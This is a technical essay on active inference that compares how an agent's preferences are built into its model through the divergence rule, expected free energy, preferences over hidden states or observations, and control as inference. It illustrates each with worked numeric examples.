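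Kiefer's averaging provides a reply. Summing the actions and earlier states out of the generative model leaves a distribution over o and s alone, so the missing dependence proves nothing by itself. But the reply works only if P(o, s) is that average, and in the test problem the average leaves the agent indifferent between the actions. If a modeller instead writes p_des into P(o, s), it is no longer the average of any model that predicts the results of both actions correctly. Champion and colleagues therefore seem to have the stronger argument for agents with preferences of their own.

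The one-model position removes the merge only for a creature whose model is accurate and whose ordinary life already goes the way it needs to. Its forecast then matches its goal, and following habit is good enough. Otherwise the merge reappears as a choice of model, which matters just as much. In the test problem, the agent is indifferent if its model is accurate, takes action 2 two-thirds of the time if its model is biased to match p_des, and always takes action 1 if it measures surprise against p_des and keeps its knowledge of action separate. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018), which is sympathetic to the theory, similarly concedes that the minimum of free energy fits the facts if one assumes an agent without preferences, and fits what the agent values if one assumes an agent with them.

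Friston soon wrote the distributions for prediction and preference separately. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) gives the agent a prior belief that its actions will minimise the KL divergence between the distribution of states it can attain and the distribution of states it desires.

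## Building the goal into the prior over actions: from divergence to expected free energy

Conditioning the farmer's model on the past gives back p0(A), the prior over actions, whatever the farmer wants. If that prior already favoured actions that lead to good outcomes, the same calculation would give back something useful. The most widely used version of active inference works this way. It leaves the model's predictions as they are and reweights the actions by a score, Q(A), which depends on p_des. In the notation of Gottwald and Braun, the reference function is

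φ(X′, S, S′, A) = p0(x, X′, S, S′|A) × p0(A) exp(Q(A)) / Z

Here x is the harvest already seen, and Z is the sum of p0(a) exp(Q(a)) over the actions, which makes the reweighted prior sum to one.

To find the action probabilities, we again sum over the other unknowns. The first factor sums to p0(x), which is the same for every action, so the result is p0(A) exp(Q(A))/Z. Machine-learning researchers call exponentiating a set of scores and rescaling them a softmax. Minimising free energy therefore returns the reweighted prior it started with, and Q alone determines which actions gain or lose probability.

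An agent of this kind can learn from experience without losing its preferences, because p_des appears only in Q.

### The divergence rule of 2013

In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston and colleagues set Q to minus the KL divergence from what the agent predicts to what it desires. They compared hidden states at the end of a plan, but the rule has the same form for outcomes:

Q(a) = −KL( p(X′|a) || p_des )

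Splitting the logarithm gives two terms:

Q(a) = H(X′|a) + Σ p(x′|a) log p_des(x′)

The first term is the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which is high when the action could lead to many different things. The second is an expected utility, with log p_des as the utility of an outcome. An agent with sharply peaked preferences mostly follows the second term, while an agent with no preferences follows the first and chooses actions with a wide range of possible outcomes.

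Control theorists already had a way to choose actions by minimising this divergence, known as KL control. Friston and colleagues instead gave the agent a prior belief that it will minimise the divergence, and the agent must infer how strongly to hold that belief. That strength is a positive number γ, the precision, which multiplies Q before the softmax. A high γ concentrates the probability on the best-scoring action. The paper gives γ a prior with mean 8. The agent's estimate of γ falls when even its favoured plans score badly, so it acts less decisively when its goals are out of reach.

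In the test problem, action 1 guarantees outcome 1, so its divergence is log(1 ÷ 1/3) = log 3, or 1.099. Action 2 leads to outcomes 2 and 3 with equal probability, so its divergence is ½ log(1/2 ÷ 1/6) + ½ log(1/2 ÷ 1/2) = ½ log 3, or 0.549. Exponentiating the negative divergences gives 0.333 and 0.577. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives action 1 a probability of 0.366 and action 2 a probability of 0.634.

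These figures use γ = 1, as Gottwald and Braun do. At γ = 8, the probability of action 1 drops to 0.012. If the agent infers γ using the 2013 updates, the estimate settles near 5.1 and the probability of action 1 is about 0.06. The ranking is the same in every case, so the rest of this section keeps γ at 1.

Jeffrey's rule gave similar probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3, and Gottwald and Braun class the two rules together because both are meant to match p_des. But the divergence rule avoids the worst fault of Jeffrey's rule. If action 2 again produces outcome 3 only once in a million tries and outcome 2 otherwise, the divergence for action 2 rises to almost exactly log 6. Action 1 then gets probability 2/3, whereas Jeffrey's rule still gave 2/3 to action 2. Making outcome 3 strictly impossible barely changes this, so the divergence rule also avoids a sudden reversal.

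The improvement comes from the direction of the divergence. KL(predicted||desired) averages over the outcomes predicted for the action, so a desirable outcome that almost never happens has almost no weight. The direction also means that if p_des gives an outcome zero probability, an action with any chance of producing it scores minus infinity and the agent never takes it. A modeller who wants the agent to tolerate small risks has to give every outcome nonzero probability under p_des.

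### Expected free energy

From 2015 on, Friston and his collaborators replaced the divergence with a quantity they called expected free energy, G, and set Q = −G. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, start from the formula for variational free energy. Since the outcomes have not happened yet, they average over predicted outcomes as well as hidden states:

G(a) = average of [ log q(S′|a) − log p(S′, X′|a) ]

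The paper then splits the joint distribution into p(S′|X′, a) and a distribution over outcomes. The second factor should be p(X′|a) by the rules of probability, which is the distribution over outcomes that the agent predicts if it takes action a. The paper instead writes P(o), with no dependence on the plan, and identifies it with the agent's preferences. This substitution merges p0 and p_des. Without it, G would not depend on p_des and would measure only how uncertain the observations are once the state is known.

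Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, make the substitution explicit by giving the new joint distribution its own symbol and calling it a biased generative model. They also note that in practice the agent's approximate beliefs replace the true p(S′|X′, a).

With p_des in place, the expression becomes

G(a) = −(expected log-preference) − (information gain)

The expected log-preference is the average of log p_des over the predicted outcomes, as in the 2013 rule. The information gain is the average KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after the observation and its beliefs before it. A low G therefore means the agent expects preferred outcomes, information about the hidden state, or both.

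The second standard form follows from an identity in information theory. The information gain equals the entropy of the predicted outcomes, H(X′|a), minus the average entropy of the outcome once the state is known. That average is the ambiguity. Substituting gives

G(a) = −(expected log-preference) − H(X′|a) + ambiguity

and the first two terms are exactly the divergence from the 2013 rule, now called risk. So

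G(a) = KL( p(X′|a) || p_des ) + ambiguity

The new score is the old one plus a penalty for actions that lead to states with unpredictable observations. When each state can produce only one observation, the penalty is zero and the two scores are equal.

van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, prove that the two forms are equal for a whole sequence of future outcomes. Most implementations instead compute G for each time step and add up the results, which requires treating the steps as independent, both in the agent's beliefs and in p_des.

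### What the information term is for

According to *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016), G makes an agent with no preferences avoid both actions that make its observations monotonous, such as closing its eyes, and states whose observations are hard to interpret, such as being in a noisy restaurant.

They demonstrate the score on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze like the one described earlier, with a cue in the lower arm and a reward in one of the upper arms. The rat has two moves and cannot leave an upper arm after entering it. The correct arm gives the reward with probability 0.98. The log-preferences, up to a constant, are 3 for finding the reward, −3 for missing it and 0 for everything else.

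At the start the rat does not know where the reward is. If it goes straight to an upper arm, its expected log-preference is zero, because 3 and −3 are equally likely. It would learn 0.595 nats about the reward's location, less than the full log 2, or 0.693, because the arm is not perfectly reliable. The cue also has an expected log-preference of zero but provides the full 0.693 nats, so the rat favours the cue by 0.098. Once it has seen the cue, the rat has nothing more to learn, and the correct arm has an expected log-preference of 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 3 = 2.88, so the rat goes there.

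The rat also learned over 32 simulated trials. The reward changed sides in the first few trials and then stayed on one side. The rat visited the cue first for about 20 trials, and after that it was confident enough to go directly to the reward.

Without the information term, this agent would have no reason to visit the cue, because before the first move every plan that ends in an upper arm has an expected log-preference of zero. In this maze, the agent needs the term only because it evaluates fixed sequences of moves. "Cue, then left" is no better than "left, then stay" if the agent must commit to "left" before it sees the cue. An agent that could evaluate the policy "visit the cue, then go where it points" would give it an expected log-preference of 2.88 and choose it for the reward alone.

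It is an imperfect substitute. When an implementation scores the two time steps separately, the plan with the lowest G at first is to visit the cue and stay there, because both steps count the same 0.693 as new information. The rat avoids staying there only because it re-evaluates its plans after each observation.

### The test problem under expected free energy

The test problem has a single decision, so an agent has no later use for anything it learns. The hidden states still affect G through ambiguity. Action 1 always leads to a state whose observation is certain, so it has no ambiguity. The ambiguity of action 2 depends on t, which sets how reliably an observation reveals the state.

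| | Action 1 | Action 2 (t = 1) | Action 2 (t = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1.099 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Expected log-preference | −1.099 | −1.242 | −1.242 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| G | 1.099 | 0.549 | 1.242 |

At t = 1 the agent behaves as it did under the divergence rule and gives action 2 a probability of 0.634. At t = 1/2 the full ambiguity of log 2 counts against action 2, so the agent prefers action 1, with a probability of 0.536 against 0.464 for action 2. The agent is indifferent when the ambiguity equals the difference in risk, 0.549, which happens at t near 0.24 and 0.76.

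The other decomposition explains the flip. Action 2 always has the worse expected log-preference. At t = 1 the agent takes it anyway, because it will learn which of two states it has reached. At t = 1/2 there is nothing to learn, so the agent maximises expected log-preference.

The agent's preference reverses between t = 1/2 and t = 1, which is hard to justify because action 2 gives outcomes 2 and 3 with equal probability at every value of t. At t = 1, the action leads randomly to one of two states, and the state then determines the observation. At t = 1/2, the two states are equivalent, and the randomness enters only when the state produces an observation. A modeller could describe the same gamble either way, and could not tell from any record of actions and outcomes in this problem which description is right.

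Gottwald and Braun trace this to how Q combines what is desirable with what is plausible. In ordinary expected utility theory, the utility function represents only desirability, and the probabilities of the outcomes enter when the agent takes the average. Q uses the probability of an observation given the state twice, once in that average and again in a separate term, the ambiguity.

A defender could reply that most agents, unlike one facing a single isolated choice, can later use what they learn. I think this is a fair defence of information gain as a rule of thumb. But if knowledge of the state is valuable because it helps the agent later, a planner that looks far enough ahead and lets its actions depend on what it observes will already account for that value when it evaluates later outcomes. G rewards the knowledge even if it improves no later outcome.

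### An action that guarantees the best outcome

Now suppose the agent has a third action, which leads to a state that always produces outcome 3, the most desired. Action 3 seems clearly better than action 2, which gives outcome 3 half the time and outcome 2, the least desired, the other half.

The divergence rule instead ranks action 2 above action 3, because action 2 has a divergence of 0.549 and action 3 has one of log(1 ÷ 1/2) = log 2, or 0.693. With equal prior probabilities, the three actions get probabilities of 0.236, 0.409 and 0.354. Raising the precision γ makes this worse by increasing the probability of action 2, which reaches about 0.75 at γ = 8.

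The agent chooses action 2 over action 3 because of the entropy term. Action 3 has the better expected log-preference by 0.549, but its entropy is zero, while action 2's is 0.693. The agent accepts a worse outcome half the time because p_des is spread out, whereas action 3 leads to a single certain outcome.

Matching would make sense if p_des described a mixture that the agent needs. An animal might need water half the time, food a third of the time and salt a sixth of the time, and an action that always gave it water would not keep it alive. But the animal needs this mixture over many choices, whereas the divergence rule scores each action on its own. With three actions, choosing each one a third of the time gives outcome probabilities of (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), which is p_des. An agent that already chooses uniformly therefore matches p_des, and Jeffrey's rule leaves its choices unchanged. The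 divergence rule changes them, giving outcome probabilities of about (0.236, 0.205, 0.559), so it fails to match p_des over repeated choices as well as failing to maximise.

The ambiguity penalty often restores the sensible order. At t = 1/2 the probabilities become 0.297, 0.257 and 0.446, so action 3 is the most probable. Action 3 is more probable than action 2 whenever the ambiguity of action 2 exceeds 0.144, which holds for t between about 0.03 and 0.97. But the penalty was not designed to do this, and it disappears when observations reveal the state exactly, so the agent then still prefers the gamble.

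### A reference that moves

There is also a technical objection, which concerns whether fitting beliefs to this reference function is variational inference at all.

In the 2013 paper, Q is a table with one entry for each plan and each possible current state. The modeller can compute it from the transition probabilities and the preferences before inference begins. Statisticians call a prior that depends on another unknown in this way an empirical prior, and such priors are common in hierarchical models. The reference function stays fixed while the agent fits q to it. When an observation is ambiguous, the scores bias the agent's beliefs towards states from which it could reach its goals. Friston and colleagues relate this to the optimism bias that psychologists find in people.

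The later score depends on the agent's beliefs, and its proponents regard this as the reason to use it. In the 2016 paper, Friston and colleagues give the example of an owl hunting a mouse it has not yet located. The owl should first fly to a vantage point. How useful this is depends on how uncertain the owl is, and a value function defined on the positions of owl and mouse cannot account for that uncertainty.

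G is calculated using the beliefs in the trial distribution, q(S′|A), so when the agent adjusts q to fit φ, G changes, and φ changes with it. Gottwald and Braun object that variational inference assumes a fixed reference, and that when the reference changes during the fit, "it is no longer clear what is actually achieved by this minimization".

To see how the usual algorithms deal with this, write p̃(A) for the reweighted prior p0(A) exp(Q(A))/Z. The total free energy then splits in two:

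F(q||φ) = Σ q(a) F_a + KL( q(A) || p̃(A) )

where F_a is the free energy of the agent's beliefs about states and outcomes, supposing that it takes action a. Bayesian model comparison has the same structure, with rival models in place of actions. There the prior over models is fixed, so a statistician can first minimise the free energy within each model and then compare the models, and the result minimises the total. In active inference, q(S′|A) affects both terms, because p̃ depends on it through Q.

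The usual algorithms ignore the second dependence. They fit the beliefs about states by minimising each F_a alone, then fit the action probabilities by minimising the total. Including the dependence would leave the update with no closed-form solution. Gottwald and Braun conclude that perception and action minimise two different free energies, and that this is a design choice which does not follow from the variational formalism.

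#### The size of the effect

We can measure the difference in the test problem at t = 1, where states and outcomes coincide, so there is no ambiguity. An algorithm that ignores the dependence uses the correct predictions and gives action 1 a probability of 0.366, as before.

Now let the agent minimise the total, leaving out Z as Gottwald and Braun do in their derivation. For each action, it has to choose predicted states q that minimise

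Σ q log(q/p0) + Σ q log(q/p_des) = 2 Σ q log( q / √(p0 × p_des) )

The first sum penalises departures from the model and the second penalises departures from the desired distribution. Together they equal twice a variational free energy whose reference function is √(p0 × p_des), so the best q is that square root, rescaled to sum to 1. For action 2, the square roots are √(1/2 × 1/6) = 0.289 for state 2 and √(1/2 × 1/2) = 0.5 for state 3. They sum to 0.789, so the minimum is −2 log 0.789 = 0.475. Action 1 can lead to only one state, so its value stays at 1.099. The softmax then gives action 1 a probability of 0.349 and action 2 a probability of 0.651.

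The action probabilities change only slightly, but the beliefs change more. Rescaling the square roots gives 0.366 and 0.634 (the match with the earlier action probabilities is a coincidence). The agent now believes that action 2 will lead to outcome 3 with probability 0.634, although the probability under the model is 1/2. Minimising the total therefore brings back the wishful predictions that this proposal was supposed to avoid.

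The effect depends on leaving out Z, which also changes with q. With Z included, p̃ sums to one for every q, and both terms of the total have a fixed minimum. If the past observation is equally probable under every action, no F_a can be lower than −log p0(x), and exact predictions reach this minimum for every action. The KL divergence has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when q(A) equals p̃(A). The total is therefore smallest when the predictions are exact and action 1 has probability 0.366, which is also the result of the algorithm that ignores the dependence.

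So the objection is weaker than it first appears when the agent can hold exact beliefs and the modeller keeps Z. It is stronger in practice because most implementations use mean-field beliefs, which usually cannot equal the exact ones. The agent then cannot reach both minima at once, and may lower the total by increasing one term to reduce the other by more. In their grid-world simulations, Gottwald and Braun found that accounting for the dependence or ignoring it could produce very different behaviour.

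The simplest remedy is to infer states first and score actions afterwards. Van Oostrum and colleagues obtain the beliefs about present and future states by Bayes' rule, then use them to compute G. They keep p_des separate from the generative model, so it doesn't shift the agent's beliefs about states. The owl's uncertainty still affects G, since the exact beliefs include it.

With this remedy, perception and action no longer minimise the same quantity. The 2016 and 2017 papers both start from the premise that everything minimises variational free energy. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* instead describes "two complementary objective functions", variational free energy for perception and expected free energy for action. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning* (2025) treats this split as a defect of existing methods and tries to restore a single quantity by adding further priors to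 the model.

### The defence that G is a prior

Proponents respond more directly to the charge that Q is not derived from variational inference by arguing that priors never are. In the 2017 paper, Friston and colleagues argue that beliefs about plans determine action and that action determines future outcomes, so plans "should, a priori, minimize the free energy of beliefs about the future". *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* (2020) calls this the only self-consistent prior an agent can have about its plans. Millidge and colleagues describe the underlying argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*. The argument is that agents minimise free energy, so they must also act to minimise it in the future, and because they do not yet know their future observations, they must minimise its expected value.

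Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) state this view especially plainly in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*. The prior probability of a course of action is a softmax of log E − G, where E represents habit. The agent's beliefs about its next action minimise the KL divergence from this prior, so they equal it. This agrees with the sum at the start of this section, in which the reference function returned the reweighted prior unchanged.

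Seen this way, the proposal is coherent. A modeller may give an agent any prior over actions, including one that depends on what the agent has already observed. If the agent completes its inference about states first, the prior is fixed by the time it is needed. The prior is still unusual, because it depends through G on the agent's whole distribution over states, whereas the empirical prior of 2013 depended on the state itself.

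The defence allows too much, because any score can go into a prior. Friston and colleagues used the divergence in 2013 and added ambiguity a few years later. Both versions count as priors over plans, although they give different results on the test problem at t = 1/2. The 2025 paper's G includes a further term for what the agent would learn about its model's parameters, and the paper then adds another for learning which of several rival models is correct. These may be sensible things to want, but calling G a prior gives no reason to include one term and leave out another.

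The appeal to self-consistency, which is meant to supply that reason, rules out an agent that acts in one way while expecting to act in another. It does not rule out an agent that follows the divergence rule and expects to, or one that maximises expected log-preference and expects to. To single out G, the argument also requires the premise that minimising free energy in the future means minimising G, which Millidge and colleagues deny.

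## Preferences over hidden states or over observations

Someone who accepts that agents should minimise G still has to say which G. The divergence rule of 2013 compared predicted hidden states with desired ones, whereas the G of the previous section has p_des over observations. Researchers use both versions and call both expected free energy:

G_obs(a) = KL( p(X′|a) || p_des(X′) ) + ambiguity

G_state(a) = KL( p(S′|a) || p_des(S′) ) + ambiguity

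G_obs and G_state have the same ambiguity term, so they differ only in the risk. The farmer wants particular harvests under G_obs and particular soil conditions under G_state, where harvests matter only through the ambiguity.

### How the two risks are related

To compare the two versions, we need to know which desired observations correspond to a given set of desired states. The usual assumption is that states would produce observations in the desired future just as they do in the model. The desired joint distribution is then p(x|s) p_des(s), and summing it over the states gives the implied desired observations:

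p_des(x) = Σ p(x|s) p_des(s)

Now take the KL divergence from the predicted joint distribution of states and observations to the desired one. We can split it in two ways. If we separate out the states first, the factor p(x|s) appears in both distributions and cancels, which leaves the risk over states. If we separate out the observations first, we get the risk over observations plus a remainder. The two results must be equal, so

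KL( p(S′|a) || p_des(S′) ) = KL( p(X′|a) || p_des(X′) ) + average of KL( p(S′|x, a) || p_des(S′|x) )

The remainder is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so the risk over states is at least as large as the risk over observations. The remainder measures how differently two observers would infer the state from the same observation if one knew which action the agent took and the other assumed beforehand that states are distributed as desired. If each observation can come from only one state, the observers always agree and the two risks are equal.

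### A variant of the test problem

The remainder can be large enough to change what the agent does. When t = 1/2, states 2 and 3 each produce outcomes 2 and 3 with equal probability. If the states have the usual desired probabilities (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), the implied desired probabilities of the observations are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Action 1 still leads to state 1, but action 2 now always leads to state 2, the least desired state.

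| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations | 1.099 | 0.405 |
| Risk over states | 1.099 | 1.792 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.693 |
| G_obs | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| G_state | 1.099 | 2.485 |

An agent that minimises G_obs is indifferent between the actions. One that minimises G_state takes action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2. The remainder for action 2 is log 4, or 1.386, because after either observation the agent is certain that it is in state 2, while the desired joint distribution gives state 2 a probability of 1/4 and state 3 a probability of 3/4.

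The agent's choice depends on whether it reaches state 2 or state 3, although nothing it can observe in this problem distinguishes them. This is less odd than it may seem, because people often care about things they cannot check. A parent wants a child at camp to be happy, and would not settle for cheerful letters. The fault of preferences over observations is that an agent can satisfy them without changing the hidden state. An agent that wants a thermometer to read 20 degrees can hold the thermometer instead of heating the room.

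Preferences over states are defined on categories in the agent's own model, so they no longer apply if learning changes those categories. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* therefore recommends preferences over outcomes when the model is unknown or its set of states is still changing.

### Four formulas and two candidate definitions

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, ask whether one definition can yield all the formulas for expected free energy in the literature. They first separate a forecast distribution, which predicts what will follow from an action, from a target distribution, which encodes what the agent wants. When researchers write P(o) for both predictions and preferences, they can easily apply Bayes' theorem invalidly, to factors from two different distributions.

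G_obs and G_state are two of their four formulas. The third is minus the information gain minus the expected log-preference over observations, which equals G_obs by the identity in the previous section. The fourth is minus the entropy of the predicted states minus the average of log p_des(X′, S′), where the desired joint distribution p_des(x, s) is p(x|s) p_des(s). The average of −log p(x|s) is the ambiguity, and the other terms make up the risk over states, so the fourth formula equals G_state. By the inequality between the two risks, G_obs and the third formula are never greater than G_state and the fourth.

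Champion and colleagues consider G_obs and G_state as candidates for the root definition. If the root is G_obs, they count all four formulas as recovered, the third as an equality and the other two as upper bounds. If the root is G_state, they recover only G_state and the entropy formula. The other two are then lower bounds, and an agent can reduce a lower bound without reducing the quantity it bounds.

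However, they also say that minimising the upper bound will minimise G_obs, which is not true in general. If the desired states in the variant problem are changed to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the desired observations become (0.3, 0.35, 0.35). G_obs is now lower for action 2, which gets probability 0.54, while G_state is lower for action 1, which gets probability 0.75. An agent that minimises G_state, the upper bound, therefore prefers the action with the higher G_obs. In ordinary variational inference, minimising a bound works because the target, −log C, is fixed and the agent can adjust q to close the gap. Here the size of the gap depends on the action. If we count only equalities, each candidate recovers itself and one other formula, and G_obs loses its advantage.

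G_state can be derived from more basic assumptions, but Champion and colleagues know of no such derivation for G_obs. The derivation they discuss, from a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, assumes that the agent's states will eventually be distributed as desired. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* gives a similar argument. For a system that reaches its desired distribution, minus the log-probability of a plan equals, on average, its risk over states plus β times its ambiguity. Here β is the uncertainty that remains about the plan once the final state is known, divided by the average ambiguity. G_state is the case β = 1, which the paper defends by appealing to the physics of systems that persist in a changing environment. In the test problem, the final state always reveals which action the agent took, so β is zero whenever there is any ambiguity, and the formula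 reduces to the divergence rule. The derivation therefore supports G_state only for agents with β = 1.

### What happens to curiosity

The information-gain formula is one of the two that G_state does not recover, and this can affect whether an agent explores. Suppose an object is on the left or the right with equal probability, and an agent can look for it or shut its eyes. If it looks, it sees where the object is, and if it shuts its eyes, it always sees darkness. There are four possible states, one for each combination of object position and action.

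An agent with no preferences among the four states gives each a desired probability of 1/4. Either action leads to two states with equal probability, so the risk over states is log 2 in both cases. Neither action involves ambiguity, because darkness is perfectly predictable. An agent that minimises G_state is therefore indifferent between looking and shutting its eyes. An agent that minimises G_obs and has no preferences among the three observations looks with probability 2/3.

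Part of this difference comes from what "no preferences" means. Equal preferences over the four states imply a desired probability of 1/2 for darkness. With those preferences, G_obs also scores looking and shutting the eyes equally, because the preference for darkness exactly cancels the information gain. But G_state also depends on how the modeller represents shut eyes. If they produce "left" or "right" at random instead of darkness, the ambiguity of shutting them rises to log 2 and the G_state agent looks with probability 2/3, even though it learns nothing with its eyes shut under either description.

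### Which preferences over observations are possible

Champion and colleagues also found that some preferences over observations do not match any preferences over states. In their example, one state produces the first of two observations with probability 0.6, and the other produces it with probability 0.4. The agent wants the first observation with probability 0.8. Solving for the desired states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. No valid solution exists, because every mixture of the two states produces the first observation with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

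When preferences are defined over states, the desired distribution over observations must be a weighted average of the distributions that the individual states produce. The farmer gets a large harvest with probability 0.8 on good soil and 0.3 on poor soil, so preferences over soil can only express a desired probability between 0.3 and 0.8. To express a desired probability of 0.95, the farmer would have to assign good soil a probability of 1.3, which is impossible.

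The test problem's original p_des fails this condition at t = 1/2. States 2 and 3 each produce outcomes 2 and 3 with equal probability, so any preferences over states imply equal desired probabilities for those outcomes, but p_des gives them 1/6 and 1/2. Preferences over states can match p_des only if t is at most 1/4 or at least 3/4.

Even when some preferences over states imply p_des, the G_state and G_obs agents can act very differently. At t = 3/4, the only such preferences are (1/3, 0, 2/3). In the original problem, action 2 leads to state 2 half the time. State 2 has a desired probability of zero, so action 2 has infinite risk over states and the G_state agent never takes it. The G_obs agent takes it with probability 0.497, although both agents have the same desired distribution of observations.

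G_obs can still be used with an incompatible p_des, because its formula needs only the predicted and desired observations. The previous section's results for t = 1/2 therefore still hold. But such an agent has no corresponding G_state, so a derivation of G_state cannot support its behaviour. According to Champion and colleagues, the modeller must either choose preferences that fit the likelihood or give up the theoretical connection between the four formulas.

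### Claims that the versions are equivalent

Millidge and colleagues call the two versions "mathematically equivalent", although they also say that moving from desired observations to desired states could change behaviour. The only assumption they state, that the agent's approximate posterior matches the true one, is not enough to make the versions equivalent. Their proof converts desired states into desired observations using the agent's own posterior over states, but Bayes' rule requires the posterior under the desired joint distribution. The variant problem satisfies their assumption because the agent's inference is exact, yet the two scores for action 2 still differ by log 4.

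*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* is more careful, writing out the remainder and stating that risk over outcomes may replace risk over states if the remainder is small. But it calls the remainder a divergence between the "predicted and true posterior", which sounds like an inference error that a better algorithm would remove. The "true" posterior here uses the agent's preferences as its prior over states, so the remainder can be large even when the agent infers states perfectly, if it expects to end up somewhere it does not want to be.

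Torresan and colleagues define preferences over states, but the agent in their grid world observes its state directly. The remainder is therefore exactly zero, and defining preferences over observations instead would make no difference.

### What current papers and software use

Papers on active inference differ on whether to define preferences over hidden states or over observations. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) defines expected free energy with preferences over states, and derives it by adding "epistemic" priors to the model. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) allows preferences over either. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) starts from preferences over observations, but says that preferences over hidden states are sometimes more convenient, particularly when the modeller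 already knows part of the environment's structure.

The main software packages define preferences over observations. The routine described in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, from the SPM package for MATLAB, measured risk over outcomes, although the paper's derivation concerns states. *Normative active inference* (2025), which uses SPM routines, also measures risk against preferred outcomes. In pymdp, a Python library, the modeller also supplies preferences over observations, which the documentation of the *Control* module describes as relative log-probabilities. The software turns these into a distribution with a softmax. The library also has separate switches for expected utility, information gain about states and information gain about parameters, so two agents built with it may minimise different quantities.

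*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) reports that designers of neural-network agents have rarely used preferences over observations. Such preferences are easy to specify, since a snapshot of the environment in the desired condition is enough, but they are hard to match when each observation is something like a large image. The review suggests using an inference model, p(s|o), to infer preferred states from preferred observations.

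This conversion can lose the preference. One natural method is to average p(s|o) over the desired observations. In the original test problem at t = 1/2, with the two actions equally likely beforehand, states 2 and 3 are equally probable given either outcome 2 or outcome 3. The inferred distribution over desired states is therefore (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which implies a distribution over desired observations of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) as well. The agent originally wanted outcome 3 three times as much as outcome 2, but after the conversion it wants them equally.

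## Multiplying the desired distribution into the model

Expected free energy, whether over states or observations, brings the agent's preferences in through a score for actions, and someone has to choose the terms of that score. A simpler merge leaves the prior over actions alone and multiplies the whole generative model by the desired distribution:

φ(X′, S, S′, A) = p_des(X′) × p0(x, X′, S, S′, A)

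Gottwald and Braun call this direct active inference and credit it to a 2018 paper by Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković. The method multiplies the probability of each possible future under the model by how much the agent wants its outcome. This is Pearl's rule for uncertain evidence, with p_des as the weights.

Summing over everything except the action gives p0(A) times a score (and a factor p0(x), which is the same for every action):

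score(a) = Σ p0(x′|x, a) p_des(x′)

An action's score is the average of p_des over the outcomes the model predicts for it. Without p_des, every action would score one, which is why conditioning on the past alone left the farmer's action probabilities unchanged.

The reference function does not contain the trial distribution q, so it stays fixed while the agent fits q to it. The objection that the target of expected free energy changes with q therefore does not apply here. Perception and action minimise the same free energy.

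### How belief propagation finds the action

According to Gottwald and Braun, Schwöbel and colleagues used the Bethe approximation, so the minimisation is done by belief propagation, which gives an exact result for the farmer's model. The algorithm starts from the desired harvest and works backwards.

Suppose the farmer's p_des is 0.9 for a large harvest and 0.1 for a small one. As before, the present soil is good with probability 0.8, and a large harvest has probability 0.8 on good soil and 0.3 on poor soil. If the farmer fertilises, the later soil is good with probability 0.9 when the present soil is good and 0.6 when it is poor. Without fertiliser these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1.

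1. The algorithm first averages p_des over the harvests that each later soil could produce. Good soil gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and poor soil gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.
2. It then averages these values over the later soils that each action could lead to. Fertilising gets 0.70 if the present soil is good and 0.58 if it is poor. Not fertilising gets 0.62 and 0.38.
3. Finally, it averages over the farmer's beliefs about the present soil, which gives 0.676 for fertilising and 0.572 for not fertilising.

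With equal prior probabilities, the farmer fertilises with probability 0.542.

The same numbers give the farmer's new beliefs about the present soil. Good soil accounts for 0.8 × (0.70 + 0.62) = 1.056 of a total of 1.248, so its probability rises from 0.8 to 0.846. Although the farmer has seen nothing new, the probability rises because good soil makes a large harvest more likely and the farmer wants one.

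### Conditioning on success

One cannot condition on a distribution, but one can invent an event whose probability varies with the outcome. Let R be a new variable that equals 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it does not, and let

p(R = 1|x′) = p_des(x′)

This is a legitimate definition because every value of p_des lies between 0 and 1. Adding R to the model gives the joint distribution p(R|X′) p0(X, X′, S, S′, A). Now suppose that the agent has seen x and assumes that it will succeed. Bayes' rule takes the joint distribution at the two known values, which is

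p(R = 1|X′) p0(x, X′, S, S′, A) = p_des(X′) p0(x, X′, S, S′, A) = φ

and rescales it. So fitting beliefs to φ is the same as conditioning on the past and on future success. The minimum free energy is −log p(x, R = 1), just as the minimum in perception is −log p(x).

Machine-learning researchers already knew this method as "control as inference" or "planning as inference". Gottwald and Braun trace it to work including a 2006 paper by Toussaint and Storkey and a 2018 review by Levine. In its general form, the probability of success is exp(r), where r is a reward that is never positive and may depend on the outcome, the state and the action. Direct active inference is the special case r = log p_des(x′). The general form can also penalize an action for the effort it takes, which a distribution over outcomes cannot do.

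Once the model contains R, the inference is ordinary Bayes and needs no separate merge. The modeller instead has to choose the probability of success, which Bayes' rule doesn't require to be p_des. The square or square root of p_des would also give every outcome a probability between 0 and 1 and keep the outcomes in the same order. In the test problem, p_des makes the agent indifferent, while its square gives action 2 a probability of 0.556 and its square root gives action 1 a probability of 0.509.

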